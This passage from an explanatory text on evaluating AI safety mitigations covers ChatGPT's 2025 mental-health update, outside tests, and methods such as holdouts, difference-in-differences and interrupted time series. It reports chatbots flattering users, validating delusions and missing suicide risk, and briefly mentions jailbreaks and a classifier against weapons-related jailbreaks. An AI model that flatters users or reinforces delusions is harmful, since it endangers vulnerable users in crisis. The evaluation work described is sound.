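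Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a month, 5,000 of them harmful. Customers responsible for 1 million conversations, including 2,500 of the harmful ones, then switch to an agreement under which the developer doesn't store their conversations. The measured rate drops from 5 to 2.8 per 10,000, although nobody's behaviour has changed. A larger sample of the stored conversations won't correct this, because the missing ones were harmful more often. Liu describes a milder version of the problem at YouTube, where violating videos may take longer to review and analysts who ignore unfinished reviews will underestimate the rate. Waiting for the reviews solves that problem, but the developer can't recover conversations it never stored.

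The developer can at least publish the share of traffic outside the sample in each period, and repeat the comparison using only the accounts that stayed in the sample throughout. In this example, those accounts had a rate of 2.8 per 10,000 in both months, so the apparent improvement disappears. To measure the rate among customers who left the sample, the developer would need a check that runs during each conversation and keeps only a count.

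## Comparing test sets, expert ratings and live traffic: ChatGPT's mental-health update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to users in mental distress. Newspapers had reported that summer on people whose delusions deepened over long conversations with the chatbot, and the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued the company. On October 27, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that responses falling short of the company's standards had become 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI measured the update with live traffic, clinicians' ratings and automated tests, and the three methods produced quite different results.

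### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI first estimated how common the relevant conversations are. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
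| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

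These figures describe the users' condition, not how well ChatGPT responded to them. If ChatGPT had mishandled the conversations of 10% of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% reduction would have lowered the number affected from 56,000 a week to 19,600. At 1%, the number would have fallen from 5,600 to 1,960. OpenAI did not publish the failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to the actual rate.

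OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It also acknowledged that false flags can outnumber real cases when an event is this rare. But it gave no error rates for its grader, so readers can't apply the Rogan-Gladen correction.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records, put the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013% and described this as converging with OpenAI's figures. The similarity doesn't support OpenAI's 0.01%, which is a share of all ChatGPT messages, because the study's figure is a share of patients with a psychosis diagnosis and the two could differ widely even if both were correct.

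### Three results for one update

The table below shows OpenAI's results from all three methods. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the test-set and live-traffic results are relative to the August 15 version of GPT-5.

| Area | Live traffic: fall in non-compliant responses | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses | Automated tests: compliant responses | Automated tests: fall in failures |
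|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

OpenAI did not make the conversion in the last column. On the suicide test, for example, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, or by 61%. All nine results show an improvement, but its size and where it was greatest depend on the method. The automated tests show far more progress on psychosis than on suicide, the clinicians found the reverse, and live traffic shows no difference between the two.

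Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Each automated test consisted of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had selected because they were likely to draw a bad response. OpenAI explained that real cases are too rare to rely on live traffic alone, and that a test on which every model scores close to 100% can't show further progress. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), these test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. OpenAI says that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

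The failure rate in live traffic is an average over easy and hard conversations:

live failure rate = Σ (share of traffic of type k × failure rate on type k)

A challenge set, a test set of deliberately difficult cases, measures the failure rate for one type of conversation but not how common that type is in traffic. The example below uses the failure rates from OpenAI's psychosis test for the hard conversations, and the other inputs are invented.

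| Type of sensitive conversation | Share of traffic | Failures before | Failures after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 2% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Hard | 5% | 73% | 8% | 89% |
| All | 100% | 5.6% | 1.9% | 65% |

With this mixture, an 89% improvement on the challenge set and a 65% improvement in live traffic are both correct. Other mixtures would fit both figures equally well. But if hard conversations made up 0.1% of sensitive traffic, the same changes would reduce live failures by only about 22%.

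Challenge sets also tend to favour the newer model. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model scores low by design. A new model that was no better overall, but had different weaknesses, would probably score higher on these cases. Adding cases that the new model handles badly, or cases chosen without looking at either model's answers, would make the comparison fairer.

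The different baselines make the disagreement harder to explain, because comparing the new model with GPT-4o should have made the clinicians' results look better. OpenAI's August post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the August and October figures use comparable definitions, the rate after both improvements should be at most 0.75 × 0.35, or 26%, of GPT-4o's. The clinicians should therefore have found a fall of at least 74%, but they found 39% for psychosis and mania. heise's *ChatGPT* said it was unclear why OpenAI had changed the comparison model.

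Differences between the graders probably account for much of the remaining gap. Two clinicians who rated the same response agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician made random mistakes on 15% of responses, they would agree about 75% of the time. With that error rate, if the true rate of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, so a 75% reduction would look like a 49% reduction.

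That explanation assumes that every response has a right verdict and that clinicians sometimes miss it. Some of the disagreement may instead reflect differences of professional opinion about how to speak to someone in crisis, which no statistical correction can resolve. Raw agreement can also overstate how consistent the raters are, because some of it happens by chance. If 80% of responses were acceptable, two people who assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time.

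### What the October figures leave open

OpenAI published no confidence intervals, and outsiders cannot calculate them without absolute rates. If the 677 responses behind the clinicians' psychosis result were split evenly between the two models, and 40% of GPT-4o's were undesired, the 95% interval around the 39% improvement would run from about 23% to 51%. If only 10% were undesired, it would run from about a 64% improvement to a slight deterioration. For live traffic, OpenAI gave neither the failure rate nor the number of conversations it examined.

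The category "does not fully comply" is also broad. It could include both a reply that omits a helpline and one that encourages a delusion. The 65% fall could come mainly from fewer mild lapses, and OpenAI did not break the figure down by severity.

The measurements are not fully independent of the training. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define good and bad responses. It used them to train the model and to score it in testing and after launch, which can inflate the scores. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check, but the clinicians came from OpenAI's own network of physicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses for the company. OpenAI did not state whether the physicians who wrote responses also rated the new model.

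Besides updating the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It credited the 65% improvement on suicide and self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together, so that figure does not measure the effect of retraining alone.

The test results were unstable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the October report, listed scores for the August and October models. Sixteen days later, the GPT-5.1 addendum reported new scores for both models under the same category names.

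| Test | October scores | Fall in failures | November scores | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% to 92.6% | 90% | 25.1% to 94.4% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% to 97.6% | 95% | 68.8% to 98.6% | 96% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% to 93.3% | 47% | 89.3% to 89.3% | 0% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% to 89.0% | 44% | 85.8% to 94.3% | 60% |

The second scoring still showed improvements on mental health and emotional reliance, but not on expressions of self-harm intent. OpenAI had cautioned that its newer tests might evolve, but it did not explain why the self-harm result changed. Neither self-harm test's results match the rise from 77% to 91% in the main report, so that figure must come from a different set of cases or scoring method. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI disclosed "vanishingly little detail" about what these benchmarks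 test.

The October addendum reports that some results got worse. The score for extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the rate of false answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Neither document reports how often the new model overblocks, for example by offering a crisis hotline to somebody who is joking or writing a novel.

### What outside testers found

Two widely reported tests examined ChatGPT before the October update. In one, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and similar subjects. Futurism reported that 63 of GPT-5's 120 responses contained harmful content, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's 120. If the two models were equally harmful, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect its early-October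 improvements.

Elaine Shen and colleagues ran a more careful experiment on August 28 and 29, 2025. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, they wrote 79 prompts that suggested psychosis and 79 similar but neutral ones, and gave all of them to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had produced a response rated how appropriate it was. The odds of a worse rating were higher for the psychotic prompts in every version:

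- about 9 times higher with GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users
- about 14 times higher with GPT-4o
- about 43 times higher with the free version

The intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-4o overlap widely. One of the researchers, Dr. Jutla, told The Washington Times (2026) that the team found no statistically meaningful difference between the two models. The study does not support the 25% improvement that OpenAI announced in August, but it is too small to rule that improvement out.

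The study is much closer to a test of OpenAI's baseline than of the updated model. Readers could easily miss this because *JAMA Psychiatry* published it in March 2026, almost six months after the update. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported the researchers' caution that at least two newer versions had appeared since their test.

A role-play exercise by British psychologists made news at the end of November 2025, after the update. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a conversation in which a character spoke of "purifying" himself and his wife with fire. ChatGPT did not challenge the idea at first, and suggested emergency services only after the character had escalated further. Serious failures were still possible, then, which is compatible with a 65% fall. The OECD's incident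 database entry, *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), classified the exercise as an event that had directly led to harm, even though the user in eWeek's example was fictional. Anyone who counts incidents to judge a mitigation would need to separate such tests from cases involving real users.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an outside before-and-after comparison. The researchers used a language model to play a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose beliefs or pseudoscience. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through the ordinary chat website and through the API, the interface software developers use, and ran 14 conversations of 20 turns in each of the four settings. Research assistants marked each reply for bad behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and good ones, such as pushing back.

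On the chat website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, although GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn. Both models suggested outside help at similar rates overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often later, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. A whole-conversation average would hide that difference, which matters because OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

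Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October with an earlier benchmark's results on the same 14 opening prompts. In mid-August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times more bad behaviour than good. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in testing procedure is a less likely explanation for the reversal. The timing fits the October 3 update, but the comparison cannot identify the cause.

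The same experiment gives a reason to distrust tests that use only the API, as most do. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, and GPT-5 showed somewhat less. The sample was small, and the research assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, but the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

Other tests were more favourable to the newer models. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) built 2,160 crisis scenarios and judged that GPT-5's responses improved the situation 86.7% of the time on average, and 91.9% of the time for suicide. GPT-5 did worst, at 76.4%, in the earliest stage of a crisis, when the signs are presumably subtler. The study compared GPT-5 with other companies' models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 had improved on earlier OpenAI models. 404 Media reported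 on a test in which researchers continued a delusional conversation for up to 116 turns. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models, and the newer GPT-5.2 did much better.

The gap between 53% harmful responses in one test and 87% helpful responses in another reflects the prompts and the scoring more than ChatGPT's behavior. A direct request for self-harm methods and an account of worsening depression test different abilities. Together, the outside tests support the view that OpenAI's newer models handle delusions better than GPT-4o did. None of them measured real traffic, so they can't confirm the 65% to 80% reduction OpenAI reported.

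### Later measurements by OpenAI

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it also reported early results from A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of the model during the same period. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental-health challenge set, down from 94.4% for the October model, but appeared slightly better among real users. It did worse on emotional reliance by both methods, and the A/B result for suicide and self-harm was neutral. OpenAI said the A/B estimates had wide error bars because bad responses are rare and the tests were relatively small.

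An outside test suggests that a neutral average can hide changes on particular questions. *Beyond Simulations* put 30 questions about suicide to several models and counted direct answers. On the five questions that clinicians had rated as high risk, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. Direct answers are not always harmful, and five questions is a very small sample, but a developer would want to read those replies individually.

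OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI reported that with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

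OpenAI again omitted the starting rates, which matters even more here because a 50% improvement in safe responses could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters. The May post includes a check on side effects that the October report lacked. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. Neither post repeated the prevalence estimates, although Platformer had hoped for new ones within a year.

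OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results from the new simulated conversations, in which an artificial user reacts to what the model writes. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, whereas the older tests judged only the final reply. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 both scored 100% on mental health, so that test could no longer show improvement. OpenAI also began using McNemar's test to mark statistically significant changes on its standard challenge sets. The test compares two models on the same cases and counts only those where one model passes and the other fails, which removes much of the noise from some cases being harder than others.

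Live traffic and testing diverged more seriously in OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). On simulated self-harm conversations, compliance fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of violating messages tripled. OpenAI called the change statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesired responses when it tested the model with real users. It released the model and promised to investigate the disparity.

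The simulated conversations may be so extreme that they hardly ever occur in practice. The live experiment may also have been too small to detect a deterioration. Suppose that 0.05% of messages involve suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, and that the model mishandles 1% of those. That makes 5 bad responses per million messages. To detect a 30% rise with the usual 80% power, OpenAI would need about 40 million messages in each group, even with a perfect grader. The system card does not give the size of the experiment, so "no increase" could mean either that the model was safe or that the experiment was too small to detect a rise.

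OpenAI had good reason to warn against comparing scores across system cards. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% on simulated self-harm conversations in the May card but 83.9% in the August card, where its failure rate was nearly twice as high. Scores can also change between cards because OpenAI retests the latest versions of its earlier models.

For some models, including GPT-5.5, OpenAI now estimates rates of disallowed content on a sample that resembles production traffic, as well as testing on the challenge sets. The GPT-5.5 system card shows why somebody should still read the failures. The model's score for hateful content fell from 94.3% to 86.8%, but OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

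## Separating the mitigation's effect from other changes

OpenAI's October 2025 report on ChatGPT's responses to users in distress did not mention a holdout, a group of users who temporarily go without a mitigation so that the developer can see how the rate changes without it. Some of the drop that OpenAI reported could therefore have happened without the update.

### Other reasons for a fall

Several mitigations may overlap, as they did in late April 2025 after OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even hourly data might not separate the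 effects of two changes made so close together.

Misuse also rises and falls on its own. Someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), thousands of people try it, and most lose interest within days. A filter introduced on the fifth day will seem to have caused a decline that had already begun. The timing of the drop in sexualised images from xAI's Grok makes it similarly unclear whether a mitigation caused it.

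Regression to the mean is harder to notice because it can occur without an outside event. Finkelstein (2020), in *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?*, explains that something that looks extreme on one measurement tends to look less extreme on a later one. Suppose a developer's weekly sample contains 20 harmful conversations on average, and the underlying rate never changes. By chance, the worst week in half a year will contain about 29. If the developer adds a filter in response to that week, the expected count for the next week is still 20, a fall of 31%, even if the filter does nothing.

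*Mean Reversion in Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a programme that offered food as a treatment for diabetes to people who qualified because their blood-sugar readings were high. Their readings improved significantly, but so did the control group's, and the estimated effect was null. Without the control group, the programme would have looked like a success. It did appear to help the people who the researchers had predicted would not improve on their own, so a treatment with a null average effect may still help some people.

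Seasons and news also change the rate. For example, a story about dangerous chatbot answers may lead curious readers to try the same questions. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* notes that a randomised trial of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional lives had no group that did not use ChatGPT, so the researchers could not separate the chatbot's effects from seasonal changes in mood.

A change in the mix of users can lower the overall failure rate even while the system gets worse for everyone. This invented example shows failures per 100,000 conversations.

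| | Share of conversations before | Share after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 80% | 40% | 50 | 55 |
| Business users | 20% | 60% | 5 | 6 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 41 | 25.6 |

The overall rate fell by 38% because business customers, who rarely trigger failures, now account for most of the traffic. The developer can remove the effect of this shift by applying each customer group's new failure rate to its old share of traffic. That gives 45.2 per 100,000, a rise of 10% from the old overall rate.

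Finally, people may react before a mitigation takes effect. *Converging Science and Policy*, an analysis of a new Arizona law on driving while intoxicated, credited the publicity campaigns with a significant reduction. If an AI company announces in February that it will ban misusers from March, some will stop early. The February baseline will then be unusually low, so the ban will look weaker than it was. Others may rush to use the system while they can, which raises the baseline and makes the ban look stronger than it was. A baseline that ends before the announcement avoids both problems.

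### The Connecticut crackdown on speeding

Social scientists worked through most of these problems decades ago, and their standard example is a road-safety campaign. In 1955, 324 people died in car accidents in Connecticut, the highest toll of the decade so far. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that convicted speeders would lose their licences for 30 days on a first offence, 60 days on a second, and indefinitely on a third. Deaths fell by 12.3% to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff said this showed the programme was "definitely worthwhile".

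Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, listed six rival explanations that a comparison of two years cannot rule out:

- other events, such as a dry year with fewer accidents
- long-term trends, such as better roads and medical care
- the publicity about the 1955 toll, which might itself have made drivers more careful
- a change in how officials recorded deaths
- the ordinary instability of the figures
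- regression to the mean

Campbell and Ross found no sign of a change in record-keeping and thought a dry year was an implausible explanation. The figures for 1951 to 1959 made the last two explanations much harder to dismiss. Deaths rose in 1955 by more than twice as much as they fell in 1956, and the fall was only slightly larger than in several other years. Campbell and Ross thought it plausible that the high number of deaths in 1955 had caused the crackdown, in which case deaths were likely to fall afterward anyway.

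The longer series also contained evidence in Ribicoff's favour. Deaths had gone up and down before the crackdown, but afterwards they did not rise in any year. Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Death rates fell in all four in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's. But over the next three years, Rhode Island's rate rose steadily while Connecticut's kept falling. Regression to the mean after one bad year does not plausibly explain a gap that kept widening for three more years.

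Statistical tests were inconclusive. In the most powerful analysis in Glass's companion article, *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, the result fell just short of the usual 5% threshold. Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had fallen steadily but that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was the reason. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) was slightly more confident, accepting based on data from the later years that the crackdown had some effect beyond regression to the mean.

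Campbell also ironically advised officials who need a favourable result, whether or not it is true, to "pick the very worst year, and the very worst social unit". A developer that uses the week of a scandal as its baseline does the same, perhaps unknowingly.

### Designs from strongest to weakest

Each of the designs below uses something different to stand in for the counterfactual.

| Design | What stands in for the counterfactual | Main assumption |
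|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Accounts that chance leaves without the mitigation | What happens in one group does not affect the other |
| Staged rollout | Regions or accounts that are still waiting | The order has nothing to do with where the risk is heading |
| Difference-in-differences | A similar group that does not get the mitigation | Both groups would have changed equally |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mix of several such groups | The mix would have kept matching |
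| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend, extended | The trend would have continued |
| Simple before-and-after | The earlier rate | The rate would have stayed the same |

The order has exceptions. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call interrupted time series arguably the "next best" approach after randomisation. A long, stable series may well be more convincing than a comparison with a group that has little in common with the one under study.

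### Randomised holdouts and staged rollouts

In a randomised holdout, a computer randomly chooses which accounts receive the mitigation and which wait. News, seasons, other updates and regression to the mean then affect both groups alike. If the groups are large enough, any later difference between them is due to the mitigation.

The developer should randomise accounts rather than single conversations. If a holdout of 5% of conversations goes without a new filter, a determined user who keeps opening new ones will reach an unfiltered one after 20 tries on average. Randomising accounts makes this harder but still possible, since someone with ten accounts has a 40% chance that at least one is in the holdout. Misuse that moves into the holdout raises the failure rate there, which makes the mitigation look more effective than it is.

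Randomisation does not help if the developer measures the wrong thing. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reported that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results were positive. It later admitted that its tests had not measured flattery in enough detail.

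A staged rollout gives the mitigation to everyone in steps. Campbell recommended choosing at random which places go first, ideally from matched pairs, so that the last ones can serve as a comparison until they receive it. The design fails if the developer starts where the problem is worst, because regression to the mean will then make the mitigation look more effective than it is. It is also weak when there are few units. With six regions, three of which go first, there are 20 ways to choose the early group, so even if the mitigation had no effect, the three early regions would show the three largest falls one time in 20.

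### A worked example

Suppose a developer applies a mitigation to a random half of its accounts and withholds it from the other half for a month. The table shows failures per 100,000 conversations.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation live | 40 | 16 | 60% |
| Holdout | 38 | 28 | 26% |

A before-and-after comparison would credit the mitigation with the whole 60%, but the rate also fell by 26% among accounts that never received it. If the first group had followed the same course, its rate would have dropped to 40 × 28/38, or about 29.5. The actual rate of 16 is about 46% lower than that:

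effect = 1 − (16/40) / (28/38) = 46%

Of the total fall of 24 per 100,000, about 10.5 would have happened anyway, and the mitigation accounts for the other 13.5.

The uncertainty depends on the number of failures in each of the four cells. With a million correctly labelled conversations per cell, the counts are 400, 160, 380 and 280. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then

√(1/400 + 1/160 + 1/380 + 1/280) = 0.12

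so the 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of 31% to a fall of 57%. This assumes that conversations are independent. If the developer instead had a million conversations per period and held out only 5% of them, the holdout would contain about 19 failures before and 14 after. The interval would then run from a 73% fall to an 11% rise.

Randomisation also allows a simpler calculation that ignores the earlier period and compares 16 with 28, a reduction of 43%. With the small holdout, the interval for that estimate is 1% to 67%, which is narrower than the interval from the other calculation because it avoids the noise in the 19 earlier failures. The developer should choose between the two calculations before seeing the results.

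### Comparisons without random assignment

Often nobody chose the comparison group by chance. A national law may force a developer to restrict a feature in one country, for example, and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The comparison can use the same arithmetic as the worked example, which economists call difference-in-differences. Its usual form subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

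With the numbers above, this gives (16 − 40) − (28 − 38) = −14 per 100,000. The expected rate without the mitigation is 30, and the observed rate of 16 is 47% lower. Subtraction and division give nearly the same result here because the two groups started at almost the same rate. If the comparison group had started at 10 and also fallen by 26%, to 7.4, the estimated fall due to the mitigation would be 57% by subtraction and 46% by division. Division makes more sense if outside events tend to change both rates by the same percentage.

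Either way, the calculation assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the mitigation. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, give an example where the comparison looks sound. The trend in traffic deaths changed in San Diego and Arizona around the time of new driving laws in 1982, but not in El Paso, Texas, where the laws had stayed the same. Campbell used pupils who study Latin to illustrate how the assumption can fail. Their English vocabulary may grow faster than other pupils', but perhaps it was already growing faster before they began. Several earlier measurements of both groups would help to show whether it was.

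The scandal that led to the national law may also have changed how people in that country use the product. The mitigation can also affect the comparison group. Campbell and Ross suggested that the Connecticut crackdown might have slowed drivers in neighbouring states, which would make the crackdown's effect look smaller. A ban's effect can look larger than it is if misusers appear to be in the comparison country by using a VPN, which disguises their location.

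Synthetic control is useful when no single group makes a good comparison. The analyst builds one from several untreated groups and chooses weights so that the mix matches the treated group's history:

effect in month t = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

Y₁ₜ is the rate in the treated group, Yⱼₜ is the rate in untreated group j, and the weights wⱼ are zero or more and add to 1. In this invented example, a developer adds a filter only in Germany, and weighting France's rates at 60% and Poland's at 40% reproduces Germany's rates from before the filter.

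| Failures per 100,000 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 28 | 34 | 31 | 26 |
| Poland | 33 | 39 | 36 | 31 |
| 60% France, 40% Poland | 30 | 36 | 33 | 28 |
| Germany | 30 | 36 | 33 | 17 |

The filter's estimated effect is a fall of 11 per 100,000, or 39%. Three months of history is worryingly short, because with enough countries to choose from, some weighted average will match Germany's rate by chance. The analyst therefore repeats the calculation for each country that has no filter. If several of them show gaps as large as Germany's, the result is weak evidence that the filter worked. The method also fails for the country with the highest rate, because no weighted average of lower rates can equal its rate, and that country is often the first to get a mitigation. Researchers have used this method, called synthetic control, to study a deepfake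 forum.

### Extending the earlier trend

If a mitigation reaches every user at once, the only comparison left is the past. An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before the change to estimate where the rate was heading. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, wrote a tutorial on the method, and later corrected its main equation in a *Corrigendum* (2020):

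Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

For an AI system, Yₜ could be the failure rate in week T. T₀ is the week the mitigation starts, and Xₜ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the weekly trend before the mitigation. β₂ is the sudden change in level when the mitigation begins, and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend from then on.

Suppose the rate starts at 50 per 100,000 and is already falling by 1 a week. In week 10 a mitigation lowers it by 12 at once and by a further 0.5 each week. Without the mitigation, the rate in week 14 would have been 50 − 14 = 36. With it, the rate is 36 − 12 − (0.5 × 4) = 22, which is 39% lower. Comparing week 14 with the average of the ten weeks before the change, 45.5, would give a fall of 52%. The equation in the 2016 tutorial had T in place of T − T₀. That version fits the same line, but in this example β₂ would be −7, and a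 reader who took β₂ for the immediate effect would understate the effect by 5.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They estimated from 59 months of data that hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by about 11%, but they listed a new diagnostic test and healthy-eating campaigns as possible confounders. AI developers rarely have 59 comparable months of data, because they release a new model every few months, which breaks the series.

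Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to adjust for seasons and for the tendency of neighbouring measurements to resemble each other. They also advise deciding in advance whether to expect a sudden drop, a change in trend or both. According to Campbell, a single series can reveal only abrupt and decisive changes. If a mitigation reaches users gradually over six weeks and the developer does not record when each user received it, its effect will blend into the background trend.

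A simple before-and-after comparison assumes that the rate would have stayed the same without the mitigation. Occasionally this assumption is good enough. If a developer switches off an image-editing tool and the tool's output drops from 5,000 harmful pictures a day to none within the hour, a seasonal change could not explain the drop. Campbell held that a rival explanation has to be plausible, not merely possible, before it counts against a result. A 30% fall over a month usually has several plausible rival explanations.

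### Is it right to withhold a mitigation?

A holdout deliberately leaves some people with a system that the developer believes is less safe. In the worked example, the mitigation would have prevented about 13 failures in every 100,000 holdout conversations, or about 128 in a holdout of a million. Many people would accept this if the failures were rude jokes, but few would if they were replies encouraging suicide, particularly as the users have probably not agreed to take part.

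A holdout is justified because the developer does not yet know whether the mitigation works. A model trained to be careful about self-harm might give a hotline number to someone who needed to talk, then end the conversation. If so, people in the holdout are better off than those who receive the mitigation. A developer who wrongly believes the problem is solved also stops looking for something better, which can do harm for years.

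Campbell discussed the trials of the Salk polio vaccine, in which some children received an injection of salt water. He thought this would have been morally impossible if there had been enough vaccine for everyone. Since most children had to go without that year anyway, choosing them at random was fair and also showed whether the vaccine worked. The argument doesn't carry over directly to software, because a developer can easily copy a filter to every user. It applies better to gradual rollouts, which developers often use in case something breaks. If some users have to wait anyway, choosing them at random doesn't prolong the wait.

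When even that is too slow, a developer can keep the holdout short and set a rule for ending it early if the difference becomes clear. It can also exclude children and the most dangerous topics from the holdout. Another option is to randomise between two promising mitigations so that everyone receives one, although this shows only which is better, not how much either improves on the old system.

Campbell's regression discontinuity design estimates a mitigation's effect without random assignment, so the riskiest accounts can all receive the mitigation. Suppose a developer restricts every account with a risk score of 80 or more. Accounts that score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, so a sudden drop in later misuse at the cutoff is evidence that the restriction works. But the result applies only near the cutoff, and the design fails if staff often overrule the score or if users learn how to stay just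 below it.

### Logging a filter's decisions before enforcing them

A developer can also test a new filter in a shadow deployment, where the filter runs on live traffic and its decisions are recorded but it blocks nothing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added such an option to its Bedrock service in April 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes this "detect mode", in which the customer sees what the filter found while the conversation continues as normal. The customer can then adjust the filter's strength before it blocks any legitimate requests.

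Anthropic used a shadow deployment to test a filter against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A low-compute first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%.

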